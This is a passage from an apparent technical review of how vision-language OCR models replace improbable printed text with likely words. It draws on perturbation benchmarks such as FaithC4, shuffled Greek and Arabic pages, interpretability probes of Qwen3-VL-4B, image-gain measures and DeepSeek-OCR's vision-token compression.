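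The VLM Qwen modernised old spellings, changing "Antient" to "Ancient" and "imploy" to "employ", while TrOCR mostly changed joined letters such as "æ". However, the two models had similar overall rates of normalisation.

Gardella and colleagues sort the VLM errors on the Uruguayan pages into four classes:

- **Incomplete transcription:** the model skips part of the page, or stops transcribing and repeats itself.
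- **Orthographic normalisation:** it corrects the spelling, punctuation or capitals of the original.
- **Spurious additions:** it writes text that matches nothing on the page.
- **Semantic substitutions and insertions:** it changes the meaning by replacing or adding words, including people's names.

The researchers' best evidence that VLMs invent text comes from a region so damaged that nobody could read it. They had told the models to mark unreadable text, but most of the models whose output they show wrote plausible words instead. The words differed from model to model, whereas a faint trace of real text should have pushed the models towards the same answer. This suggests that the words came from the models' priors.

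The substitutions are more worrying, because in most of the examples the original words were clearly legible. But the researchers chose the examples by inspection and didn't report how often each class occurred for either the VLMs or the traditional engines. The examples show that these errors happen, but not how common they are or how much rarer they are in docTR's output.

Counting hallucinations would also require a clearer definition. Gardella and colleagues define a hallucination as plausible text that the image doesn't support, and they class confusion between "e" and "c" as an ordinary recognition error. But writing "has" for "had" fits both descriptions, because the output would be the same whether the model misread one letter or substituted a more likely word.

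Farazi and colleagues used simple rules to sort errors on lines from handwritten Arabic manuscripts. They classed 47.7% of Tesseract's errors as omissions and 0.1% as hallucinations. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 11.9% and 15.9%. This fits the idea that a VLM fills in text that an older engine would leave out. But both systems had a CER of about 70% on these lines, so these figures mostly reflect what they write when they can barely read the page. They are weak evidence about how often a VLM replaces a clearly legible word.

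## What happens when the printed text is made improbable?

On an ordinary page, the most likely word is usually also the printed one, so a correct transcription doesn't show whether the model relied on the letters or on its language prior. A perturbation test separates the two. Researchers alter some words in a text file, for example by changing "problem" to "prbolem", turn the file into a clean page image, and score the model's output against the altered text. The letters are as sharp as on an unaltered page, but the language prior now favours a string that isn't printed there.

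Lee and colleagues contrast this method with tests that blur or cover letters, where the model can only guess or leave a gap. This method keeps the improbable text visible, so the right answer is on the page, and the researchers know it exactly because they made the page.

The unaltered version of each page is the control. Subtracting its error rate from that of the altered version removes the mistakes a system would have made anyway, such as those caused by the font. We can attribute the remaining errors to the system's prior toward likely words only if the altered strings are as easy to see as the originals, and that assumption is the weak point of these tests.

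### The FaithC4 test

Lee and colleagues built a test set called FaithC4 from web text. It has 1,455 single-page documents, of which 500 are in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The English pages average 599 words in small serif type. The researchers made three altered versions of each English page, changing only words of at least four letters:

- **Scrambled:** the inner letters change order, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
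- **Look-alike:** similar letters replace some of the originals, as in "stsndord".
- **Random:** random letters replace the whole word, as in "xkpmewqi".

Each version changes about 5% of the characters on the page. Random substitution changes every letter of a word, so it reaches 5% by altering only 4.1% of the words, compared with 7.3% for scrambling and 7.7% for look-alikes.

Fifteen systems transcribed the pages. The general-purpose VLMs received a prompt to transcribe all the text, with no mention of errors. The table shows each system's WER on the clean English pages and how many percentage points each alteration added to it.

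| System | Type | Clean WER | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docTR | Traditional | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General | 2.46% | +0.97 | +1.65 | +0.68 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialised | 0.14% | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 |
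| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General | 0.67% | +2.44 | +2.23 | +0.79 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR-specialised | 3.04% | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR-specialised | 1.48% | +3.19 | +1.70 | +0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
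| Gemma4-E2B | General | 0.87% | +3.44 | +3.13 | +1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

If a system misread every scrambled word and made no other new mistakes, its error rate would rise by about 7.3 points. The error rates of the two traditional engines rose by less than 0.2 points, while InternVL3.5-4B's rose by almost the full 7.3. A clean-text benchmark wouldn't predict this difference. Tesseract and Qwen3-VL-4B were practically tied on the clean pages, but scrambling added about 20 times as many errors for Qwen as for Tesseract.

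Lee and colleagues conclude that traditional engines degrade least, OCR-specialised VLMs more, and general-purpose VLMs most. Their results separate the traditional engines from nearly all the VLMs, but the two kinds of VLM overlap heavily. On scrambled pages, the median rise was slightly higher for the specialised models (2.47 points) than for the general-purpose ones (2.37), but the other two alterations produced the order Lee and colleagues describe.

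They also say that the order follows the strength of each model's language prior, which they inferred from the type of system rather than measured. Gemini-3-Flash doesn't easily fit this explanation. It presumably has a much stronger language model than InternVL3.5-4B, yet altered text barely affected it. The Bayesian account allows for this if Gemini gets much better evidence from the image.

The results in the other languages are less consistent. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the researchers replaced blocks of four characters and left out scrambling. Random characters raised Gemma4-E2B's CER by 8.63 points and Tesseract's by 0.70, while Qwen3-VL-4B's fell by 0.22. In Korean, scrambling added 0.16 points to Tesseract's WER and between 0.99 and 4.45 points to the VLMs'. But Tesseract's small rise doesn't make it a good choice for Korean, because it got 40.1% of the words wrong even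 on clean pages.

These figures leave out pages on which a system failed completely, for example by refusing or looping. Such failures were about as common on clean pages as on altered ones, so the omission probably doesn't distort the comparison much. But some results are based on fewer pages as a result, such as those for Gemma4-E2B on Chinese, which use 255 of the 500 pages.

### How often did the models restore the original word?

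Lee and colleagues sorted the wrong outputs for scrambled English words into four categories, because a rise in WER doesn't show what a model wrote in place of the altered word. An output was "rewritten" if it was the original word and "close" if it was within two character edits of the printed string. The other two categories covered outputs that were further away. The share of rewritten outputs was 58.63% for olmOCR-2, 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B, 1.65% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and zero for Gemini-3-Flash and both traditional engines.

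These figures can't be shares of all altered words, although Lee and colleagues describe them that way. The categories add up to 100% for each system, and none is for words the system copied correctly. If they covered every scrambled word, olmOCR-2 would have restored more than half of those it saw, no system would have copied a single one correctly, and Tesseract's WER should have risen by about 7 points instead of 0.17. Tesseract's percentages correspond to just 141 of the roughly 22,000 scrambled words in the English test.

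The percentages must therefore be shares of the errors. olmOCR-2 misread 4.81% of the scrambled words and restored the original word in 58.63% of those errors, so it restored about 2.8% of all scrambled words, or one in 35.

In an earlier study of 1,706 scientific papers and software documents, Lee and colleagues state that their percentages cover only the words a model got wrong. Their results also show that these percentages can mislead on their own. When look-alike letters replaced the originals in scientific papers, GLM-OCR restored the original word in 66% of its errors, and Qwen3-VL-4B did so in 64% of its own. But GLM-OCR's F1, a word-level accuracy score, fell by only 1.6 points, while Qwen's fell by 14.2.

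Errors on look-alike letters are also poor evidence of a language prior. If the researchers change an "e" to a "c" and an engine mistakes the "c" for an "e", it restores the original word by accident. This is probably why Tesseract restored the original in 14.7% of its look-alike errors on the scientific papers, but in none of its errors on scrambled words. Some substitutions in FaithC4, such as "rn" for "m", are hard for anyone to see at normal reading size.

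Scrambling a word's letters gives cleaner evidence. When a model transcribes "sdanartd" as "standard", knowledge of the word is by far the best explanation, because several letters have to move and simple confusion between letter shapes wouldn't move them.

### Errors on words that nobody altered

Restored words account for only a small part of the increase in word error rate (WER) in FaithC4. Scrambling 7.3% of the words on the page raised olmOCR-2's WER by 3.42 points. The model restored 2.8% of the scrambled words, which contributed about 0.2 points of that increase. All its errors on scrambled words, including restorations, contributed about 0.35 points.

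Lee and colleagues found that many of the other errors were in unaltered words. The error rate on these words rose most for Qwen3-VL-4B, to 7.3 times its level on clean pages. It rose to 6.3 times for Qwen3.5-4B and to between 1.2 and 2.7 times for Tesseract and docTR.

These multiples depend on matching each output word to a word on the page, which can go wrong. Suppose the page reads "the sdanartd form" and the model writes "thesdanartd form". The model has dropped one space, but a word-by-word comparison counts two errors: a missing "the", which is an unaltered word, and a wrong word in place of "sdanartd".

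The problem may be larger than it appears on full pages. Qwen3-VL-4B apparently misread only 3.95% of the scrambled words on full pages, but it got 30.8% of them wrong in the highlighted-word test.

Errors counted against the wrong words could explain the gap. An average scrambled page has about 44 scrambled words and 555 others. Qwen's rates imply about 1.7 errors on the scrambled words and 14 extra errors on the rest. If all 14 belonged to scrambled words, the model would have misread about 36% of the scrambled words, which is not far from 30.8%.

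However, the agreement may be a coincidence. Reading a highlighted word seems to be harder for the model than transcribing a page, since it also misread 3.6% of the unaltered words in that test. And the matching would have to misplace almost nine in ten of these errors, far more than stray spaces are likely to cause. Checking a sample of the matched pages by hand could settle the question. Until then, the sevenfold rise is uncertain, but the overall WER figures are more reliable because WER counts an error wherever it falls.

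### Shuffled letters and shuffled words in Greek and Arabic

FaithC4 alters single words and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. To test word order separately, Karamolegkou and colleagues rendered Ancient Greek prose and passages from 35 Arabic books as images, with one series of versions with shuffled words and another with shuffled letters.

Each series ran from mild to severe. In the mildest versions, the researchers swapped neighbouring words, or neighbouring letters within words, in about 5% of cases. In the most severe word version, they shuffled all the words in each sentence. In the most severe letter version, they shuffled all the letters in a sentence and regrouped them into strings of the original word lengths, leaving hardly any real words.

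The table gives the median change in CER, in percentage points, between the clean text and the most severe versions.

| System | Words shuffled, Greek | Words shuffled, Arabic | Letters shuffled, Greek | Letters shuffled, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | +0.05 | 0.00 | +2.79 | +2.53 |
| Tesseract | −0.01 | −0.38 | +6.05 | +5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | +0.20 | 0.00 | +12.61 | +14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +0.17 | +1.65 | +12.62 | +23.56 |
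| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.44 | +1.24 | +16.85 | +10.55 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +0.62 | +0.79 | +17.09 | +11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.35 | +1.02 | +42.45 | +26.24 |

Shuffling the letters hurt every VLM more than either traditional engine, in both languages. Poor reading of clean pages can't explain all of this. DeepSeek-OCR and Tesseract had similar CERs on clean Greek text, ignoring accents (5.9% and 5.5%), but shuffling raised DeepSeek-OCR's CER by twice as much. The increases are much larger than in FaithC4, partly because the researchers disrupted every word, whereas FaithC4 disrupted one in fourteen.

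Arabic letters join and change shape according to their neighbours, so moving a letter can alter how the text looks as well as how probable it is. Karamolegkou and colleagues kept each letter together with its vowel marks and measured how many shapes changed. These changes didn't consistently predict which texts the systems read worse, although the researchers couldn't rule out an effect.

Shuffling the words had very little effect on transcription, which is surprising if a VLM's main advantage over older recognisers is that its prior covers whole sentences. This is probably because a clearly printed word like "standard" usually doesn't resemble a much more probable string, even in a nonsensical sentence, whereas "sdanartd" does. Context should matter more when the letters are ambiguous, but these pages were clean. For legible print, then, the errors seem to come mostly from expectations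 about how words are spelled rather than how sentences continue.

### Signs in photographs

Similar errors occur with text in photographs. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Shu, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" in a picture of one sign and "PULL" to "PULLa" in a picture of another. Models such as Qwen2-VL still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". These words are common, and people expect to see them on a roadside building and a door, so the rest of the picture may strengthen the prior.

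The two edited signs only illustrate the problem. To measure it, Shu and colleagues assembled TextHalu-Bench, a set of 1,740 questions about text in photographs. They took the photographs from public collections of street scenes, number plates, industrial parts and similar material, and looked for text with little meaning, such as isolated numbers, cut-off words and rare strings. Some questions ask the model to read the text, and others ask something that depends on having read it correctly.

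People scored 96.8 on the benchmark. The best model that Shu and colleagues tested without modification, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 48.3. GPT-4o scored 45.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2 and LLaVA-1.5 21.4. Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, for example in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, but the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

The gap between people and models also can't be attributed to the language prior alone. The benchmark deliberately includes partly hidden text, low contrast and unusual fonts, which make reading harder whatever the text says. Unlike FaithC4, it has no matching set of the same pictures with ordinary words. A model that recognizes characters poorly could get a low score even without a language prior. The "MMOTEL" picture is better evidence of the prior's effect because the wrong answer is the expected word, but it is a single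 example.

### Are unfamiliar strings simply harder to read?

A model could do worse on altered text without preferring likely words. It may have learned to recognise common groups of letters by their overall appearance, and so have trouble with groups it has rarely seen. Karamolegkou and colleagues raise this possibility, and their results can't rule it out because CER doesn't show whether the wrong outputs were real words. In their most severe shuffling, most strings no longer had an original word that a model could restore.

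The random strings in FaithC4 suggest that unfamiliarity matters a good deal. Qwen3-VL-4B never restored a word from random letters in the highlighted-word test, yet random strings raised its WER on full pages by 1.33 points. Scrambling words raised WER by 3.31 points but also altered more words. Dividing each rise by the share of words altered gives about 0.32 extra errors per random string and 0.45 per scrambled word, so most of the per-word increase remained when there was no likely word to restore.

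Tesseract's results in Korean are also hard to explain by a strong prior. Random syllables raised its WER by 3.59 points, more than any VLM's. Lee and colleagues drew the replacements from all 11,172 possible Korean syllable blocks, many of which rarely or never occur in ordinary text, so Tesseract has presumably seen few examples of those.

But unfamiliarity doesn't explain what the VLMs wrote for scrambled words. If "sdanartd" were merely hard to read, a model should produce varied misreadings, most of them close to the printed string. None of Tesseract's 141 errors on scrambled words was the original word, but over half of olmOCR-2's were, even though the original word wasn't on the page. Chance misreadings would almost never match the original that often.

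Both explanations are therefore probably right. VLMs replace legible strings with likely words, but most of the additional errors on altered text seem to be of other kinds, so the rise in WER or CER is a poor estimate of how often a model makes this substitution.

The two explanations also overlap, since a recogniser that is less accurate on rare letter sequences has in effect learned which sequences are likely, like the LSTM that Sabir and colleagues tested. They differ in where the letters get lost. A change in decoding might recover letters that reach the decoder but are overridden there, but it won't recover letters that the encoder never represented properly.

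### Larger models aren't steadily worse

If rewriting depended only on the strength of the language model, larger models should rewrite more. Lee and colleagues tested two families of general-purpose VLMs on scrambled English pages. The table shows how many points scrambling added to each model's WER, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Size | Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.80 | not tested |
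| 2 | +0.97 | +1.04 |
| 4 | +1.48 | +2.04 |
| 8 or 9 | +1.64 | +1.52 |
| 27 or 30 | +1.44 | +1.88 |

(The figures for the 4-billion models are lower than in the main test, apparently because the researchers used a different set of altered pages, so they are comparable only with each other.)

Sensitivity does not rise or fall steadily with model size in either family. Lee and colleagues say that it peaks at 4 billion parameters. That is true of Qwen3-VL, but in Qwen3.5 the smallest model had the largest rise for all three kinds of alteration. They suggest that larger models have both stronger language priors and better vision, and that these partly offset each other.

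Figures from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger of two models misread fewer words, but that its mistakes were more often the expected word. On scientific papers with scrambled words, the F1 of Qwen3-VL-4B fell by 11.4 points, while that of the 235-billion-parameter version fell by 6.5. But the larger model restored the original word in 69% of its errors, compared with 54% for the smaller one.

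The effect of size may also depend on how well a model knows the script. In FaithC4's size comparison, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was the least sensitive member of its family. But in the Greek test by Karamolegkou and colleagues, shuffling letters raised its CER by 42.45 points, compared with 16.85 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller model was also weaker on clean Greek, with a CER of 10.2% against 6.6% when accents are ignored, so it probably had less visual evidence to counter its predictions of likely text.

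## Does the model miss the letters, or see them and overrule them?

When a VLM writes "standard" for "sdanartd", the order of the letters may never have reached the decoder in a usable form. Or the decoder may have had the right order and still given the familiar word a higher probability. A change in decoding or a better prompt could fix only the second problem.

In the Bayesian account, missing the letters and overruling them are two ends of a scale. The model has missed the letters if the image doesn't favour "sdanartd" over "standard". It has overruled them if the image favours "sdanartd" by a million to one but the prior favours "standard" by a billion to one. Many errors may fall in between, with only weak evidence for the order on the page.

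The two explanations predict different internal states in the model. If the model misses the letters, its states for the printed string and the familiar word should be almost the same throughout, and no analysis should recover the printed letter order from them. If the model sees the letters but its prior overrules them, the printed order should be recoverable at some stage before the familiar word replaces it.

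### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

A decoder is a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-VL-4B. The decoder keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer updates it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, including the vision tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

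Lee and colleagues recorded both steps during their highlighted-word test, which included an unaltered version of each page. For the feed-forward step, they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for the altered and unaltered versions at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For attention, they divided the weight on the highlighted word in the altered version by the weight in the unaltered version.

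| Layer (from 0) | Similarity, scrambled | Similarity, random | Attention ratio, scrambled | Attention ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 2.14 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9994 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.882 | 0.793 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| 35 | 0.602 | 0.321 | 1.39 | 1.13 |

Lee and colleagues scrambled 409 of the words, and the model restored 20 of them (the 4.9% mentioned earlier). Attention to the scrambled words rose at some layers, so the researchers conclude that the model detects the scrambling but fails to act on it.

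They then sorted the scrambled words into four equal groups by how close their last-layer vectors were to those for the original words. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the closest group and one was in the next. They conclude from this that the model rewrites a word when the alteration barely changes the model's internal representation.

These conclusions are hard to reconcile because in the first the model overrules the letters, while a representation that barely changes sounds more like the model missing them.

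The attention result is also weak evidence about rewriting, because it averages over all the scrambled words, and the model restored only 5% of them. In the group that contained nearly all the restored words, attention to the highlighted word was lower than in the group with the least similar vectors. Random strings attracted less extra attention than scrambled words, although they are at least as strange.

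The similarity result may be an effect of the rewriting rather than its cause. The model uses the last layer's vector to choose the first token of its answer, so if it is about to write "standard" for both versions, the two vectors will probably be similar. Sorting the words by their similarity at an earlier layer would be a better test, but the published groupings use only the last layer.

High similarity also doesn't guarantee rewriting. In Lee and colleagues' closest group, the model restored 19 of about 102 scrambled words, or about 19%, and did something else with the other 81%. Some of those may have been copies that begin with the same token as the original word. The paper gives the group's rate as 4.66% because it divides the 19 restored words by all 409 scrambled words.

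### Is there a cutoff at eight letters?

The model restored no scrambled word of eight letters or more, which Lee and colleagues describe as a sharp cutoff. They suggest that scrambling a long word changes its representation too much for the model to match it to a known word.

The model restored long words clearly less often than short ones, but there is little evidence that it stops restoring words above seven letters. It restored two of the 63 seven-letter words and none of the 138 longer ones. If the longer words were equally at risk, both restored words would still fall in the seven-letter group about 10% of the time, and finding none among 138 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The decline with length also doesn't show whether the model misses the letters or sees and overrules them, because a model that misses some of a long word's displaced letters may still pick up others.

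In another 3.9% of cases, the model answered with an unrelated word, often a prominent one from elsewhere on the page. In an audiobook listing about the keto diet, for example, it answered "keto" when the highlighted word had been "health" before it was altered. In most of these cases the model probably read the wrong part of the page, since 2.8% of the answers for unaltered words were unrelated too. This is a third kind of failure, different from missing the letters of the right word or overruling them. Lee and colleagues instead think the alteration had made the highlighted word unreadable.

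### Finding a word and reading it

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied questions about images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In several families of VLMs, the deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. The paper concludes that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

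This conclusion is too strong for transcription, because attention weights show where a model takes information from, but not what that information is. A decoder that writes "standard" for "sdanartd" should attend to the scrambled word on the page whether it misses the letters or overrules them.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model that do the reading. Each layer has several attention heads, which can each draw information from different parts of the input. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) hid a number in pages of filler text, showed the model the pages as images, and asked for the number. They looked for heads whose strongest attention fell on the right part of the image as the model wrote each correct token, and called them OCR heads. These overlapped little with the heads that copy answers from ordinary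 text. Of the heads in either group, 35% belonged to both in Qwen2-VL-7B and 13% in InternVL2-8B.

In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe text instead of answering a question about it, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 of the top 20 heads for reading text were also among the top 20 for copying text. That is a 48% overlap by the measure Baek and colleagues used, so the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Their models and tasks also differ. Disabling the smaller model's top 20 text-copying heads raised the edit distance of its transcriptions from 11% to 62% of their length, so the overlap in function is real at least in that model.

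Huangfu and colleagues also separated where a head attends from what it passes on. They used 184 pairs of text images that differed in one character. For one image in each pair, they kept the attention weights but replaced what the heads took from that character's position with what they took from the same position in the other image. On average, this multiplied the odds of the other image's character relative to the original by nearly 90. The same change at unrelated positions had almost no effect.

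So the identity of a single character can reach the output through these heads. The model still favored the original character, which means that other parts of the model must carry information about it too. But the experiment used only pairs in which the model read both characters correctly, so it doesn't show whether the same information gets through when the model rewrites a word.

Some of this information also seems to concern whole words. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that output "bike" when they attended to that printed word, and "feathers" when the researchers redirected them to a bird's wing. They could also identify printed words from the vision tokens at the decoder's first layer. The encoder may therefore represent "sdanartd" as something close to "standard" before the decoder processes it. That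 would count as missing the letters, even though knowledge of words caused it. However, the study tested only real words that form a single token, so its results don't show how the encoder represents a misspelling.

### When does the text reach the answer?

Qwen3-VL-4B's early layers represent the altered words and the originals almost identically, which might suggest that the model can't tell them apart. Steinberg and Gal (2026) provide another explanation in *Where Vision Becomes Text*. They erased the text from photographs with image-editing software and recorded how the model's internal vectors changed. Then they removed the main directions of change from the vectors at different layers and tested whether the model could still read.

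Reading in Qwen3-VL-4B depended most on layers 16 to 20. Removing the text signal at layer 18 lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The critical layers came earlier in Phi-4 (3 to 9) and InternVL3.5-4B (2 to 3).

In the highlighted-word test, the vectors also began to diverge noticeably at about layer 16. Lee and colleagues measured them at the last token of the prompt, which is the same in every version. If information about the highlighted word doesn't reach that position until the middle layers, the early vectors there will be almost identical even if the vision tokens have preserved every letter.

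The match between the two studies is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the most sensitive layer in Qwen3-VL-4B shifted to layer 30 on OCRBench and to layer 4 on a set of infographics. Steinberg and Gal also warn that their method is less reliable on dense pages, where it is hard to erase text without disturbing the layout.

### Measuring how much an error depends on the image

Image gain, the measure that Karamolegkou and colleagues used, tests whether a model would have written a token without the page. For the *k*th token in the output, it is:

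$$\text{gain}(t_k) = \log P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}, i) - \log P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Both terms also include the prompt. Suppose a model writes "now" where the page says "not", and gives "now" a probability of 80%. If the probability is 40% without the image, the gain is ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69. If it is 1% without the image, the gain is ln(0.8/0.01), or 4.4. The model writes the same word with the same confidence in both cases, but the image contributed far more in the second.

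Karamolegkou and colleagues compared two kinds of error in three models. In the first, the model got the letter right but an accent or similar detail wrong. In the second, it wrote a different word in the same script. The table shows the median gain for the tokens in each kind of error.

| Model | Greek, detail wrong | Greek, word wrong | Arabic, detail wrong | Arabic, word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
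| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |

For the typical wrong-word token in Greek, the image made olmOCR-2's choice only 1.2 times as probable, but made Qwen3-VL-8B's about 7 times as probable. Because some pages are harder than others, the researchers also compared the two kinds of error within each page. The gain for wrong words was 0.31 lower than for wrong details in olmOCR-2, but 0.68 higher in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the difference of 0.10 was too small to distinguish from chance.

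Errors that look the same can therefore have different causes. In Greek, olmOCR-2 seems to write many wrong words that it would have given a high probability without the page, while something in the image makes Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words more likely. The olmOCR-2 result is the weaker of the two, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time and it was one of three comparisons. The contrast between the two models also didn't recur in Arabic, where wrong words had the lower median gain in all three models.

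A low gain doesn't mean a token is wrong, either. Correct Greek tokens had a median gain of 0.68 in olmOCR-2 and 0.45 in Qwen3-VL-8B, because much of any text is easy to predict. The later tokens of a wrong word may also have a low gain because its first token makes them predictable.

Image gain alone can't show whether the model missed the letters or saw them and overruled them. A page showing "sdanartd" makes "standard" much more probable than it would be without any page, so the gain should be high in both cases. A low gain does suggest that the model guessed and hardly used the image.

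Calculating the gain for the printed string as well would help. If *a* is the printed string and *b* is the one the model wrote, adding up the gains of their tokens and applying Bayes' rule gives:

$$\text{gain}(a) - \text{gain}(b) = \log \frac{P(i \mid a)}{P(i \mid b)}$$

The prior cancels, leaving only the visual evidence. In the earlier example, where the image favours "prbolem" over "problem" by 1,000 to 1, the difference is ln 1,000, or 6.9. A clearly positive difference would mean the prior had overruled the letters, and a difference near zero would mean the model had missed them. The result would be approximate, because a model's output without an image only estimates its prior. Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the gain only for the tokens each model wrote.

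### Overruling in colours and counts

The best evidence from inside models that they see the correct answer and overrule it comes from tasks other than reading. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures altered so that the correct count differed from the familiar one, and trained small classifiers to read the count from a model's internal states at each layer. Among cases where the model wrongly gave the familiar count, 49.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one had a classifier favouring the correct count at an intermediate layer before the familiar count replaced it.

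Similarly, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that when models called a blue banana yellow, their internal states represented "blue" almost as strongly as when they answered correctly.

But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested this by swapping internal states between images with different answers. In some late layers, a classifier could still recover the correct label, but swapping the states no longer consistently moved the model towards the other image's answer.

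It's also unclear how well these results apply to print. The colour of a banana fills a large part of the picture, but the order of two letters may depend on detail within one or two vision tokens, so an encoder could easily lose the letter order even if it preserves the colour. Even in the counting test, the classifiers found no clear sign of the correct answer in a large share of the errors.

### The same page with a different instruction

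For text, the clearest evidence that usable letters reach the decoder comes from changing the prompt. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to copy everything exactly and not correct any words, scrambling added 1.07 points to its WER instead of 2.04. The encoder processes the page without the instruction, so the decoder received the same vision tokens both times. Those tokens must have contained enough information to avoid many of the original errors. But the comparison covers errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of the avoided errors were restored words. The remaining errors could have occurred because the model missed the letters or because it overruled them.

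## What is lost when a page is squeezed into few vision tokens?

The decoder can use only the information about the letters that the encoder passes on, and some developers deliberately make the encoder pass on very little to save computation. A language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A picture of a page can take up fewer tokens than the text printed on it, so a model may be able to process a long text with less computation as a series of images. Researchers call this optical compression. With fewer vision tokens per page, the visual evidence for each letter is likely to be weaker, and the decoder has to rely more on its language prior.

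### How DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page

Wei, Sun and Li (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind in *DeepSeek-OCR*. Its encoder cuts a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A small network processes the patches in local windows, and two further layers merge the 4,096 vectors into 256. A larger network then relates every vector to all the others, which is the computationally demanding step. The decoder has 3 billion parameters and uses about 570 million of them for each token.

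Each of the four basic modes uses one vision token for every 64-by-64-pixel square, so the program can save tokens only by shrinking the page. The last two columns below show the effect on a page of 4,000 characters that fills the whole image.

| Mode | Image size in pixels | Vision tokens | Pixels per character | Characters per vision token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 × 512 | 64 | 66 | 63 |
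| Small | 640 × 640 | 100 | 102 | 40 |
| Base | 1,024 × 1,024 | 256 | 262 | 16 |
| Large | 1,280 × 1,280 | 400 | 410 | 10 |

In Tiny mode, each character gets a space about 6 pixels wide and 11 high, including the gaps around it. For large pages, Gundam mode adds separate 640-pixel tiles to a view of the whole page.

Wei and colleagues tested Tiny and Small modes on 100 English pages from the Fox benchmark. They define the compression ratio as the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of vision tokens. Precision was about 97% at ratios below 10 and about 60% near 20, but the 60% figure comes from only four pages.

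The result also depends on more than the ratio. Tiny mode scored 96.5% at a ratio of 10.5, while Small mode scored 91.5% at 10.6. The Small-mode pages were longer, and Wei and colleagues suggest that longer pages are harder because their layouts are more complex and because their text may blur at 512 or 640 pixels.

Dense pages need far more vision tokens than sparse ones. On a set of real documents, Tiny mode's output for slides had a normalised edit distance of 0.116 from the correct text, where 0 is a perfect match. For newspapers, which had 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens per page, the distance was 0.94 in Tiny mode, 0.645 in Base and 0.122 in Gundam.

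The same team's *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) keeps the decoder but replaces the larger network in the encoder with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. It scored 91.09 overall on OmniDocBench v1.5, a benchmark of document conversion, compared with 87.36 for the original. But it uses between 256 and 1,120 vision tokens per page, so this result doesn't show how well it would work with as few tokens as Tiny mode uses. Starting the encoder from a language model might let knowledge of likely words shape the vision tokens, although nobody seems to have tested this. FaithC4 results on scrambled words show that the new model's accuracy still depends on whether words are spelled normally.

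### Absurd words and random letters

Liang and colleagues tested how much of the text came through the vision tokens and how much the decoder filled in. They rendered the text of 112 Fox pages as clean images and altered it in several ways. In one version, they replaced important words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In another, they swapped two letters in some of the words. In the hardest version, they replaced all the text with strings of 2 to 10 random letters in mixed upper and lower case.

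| Text | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

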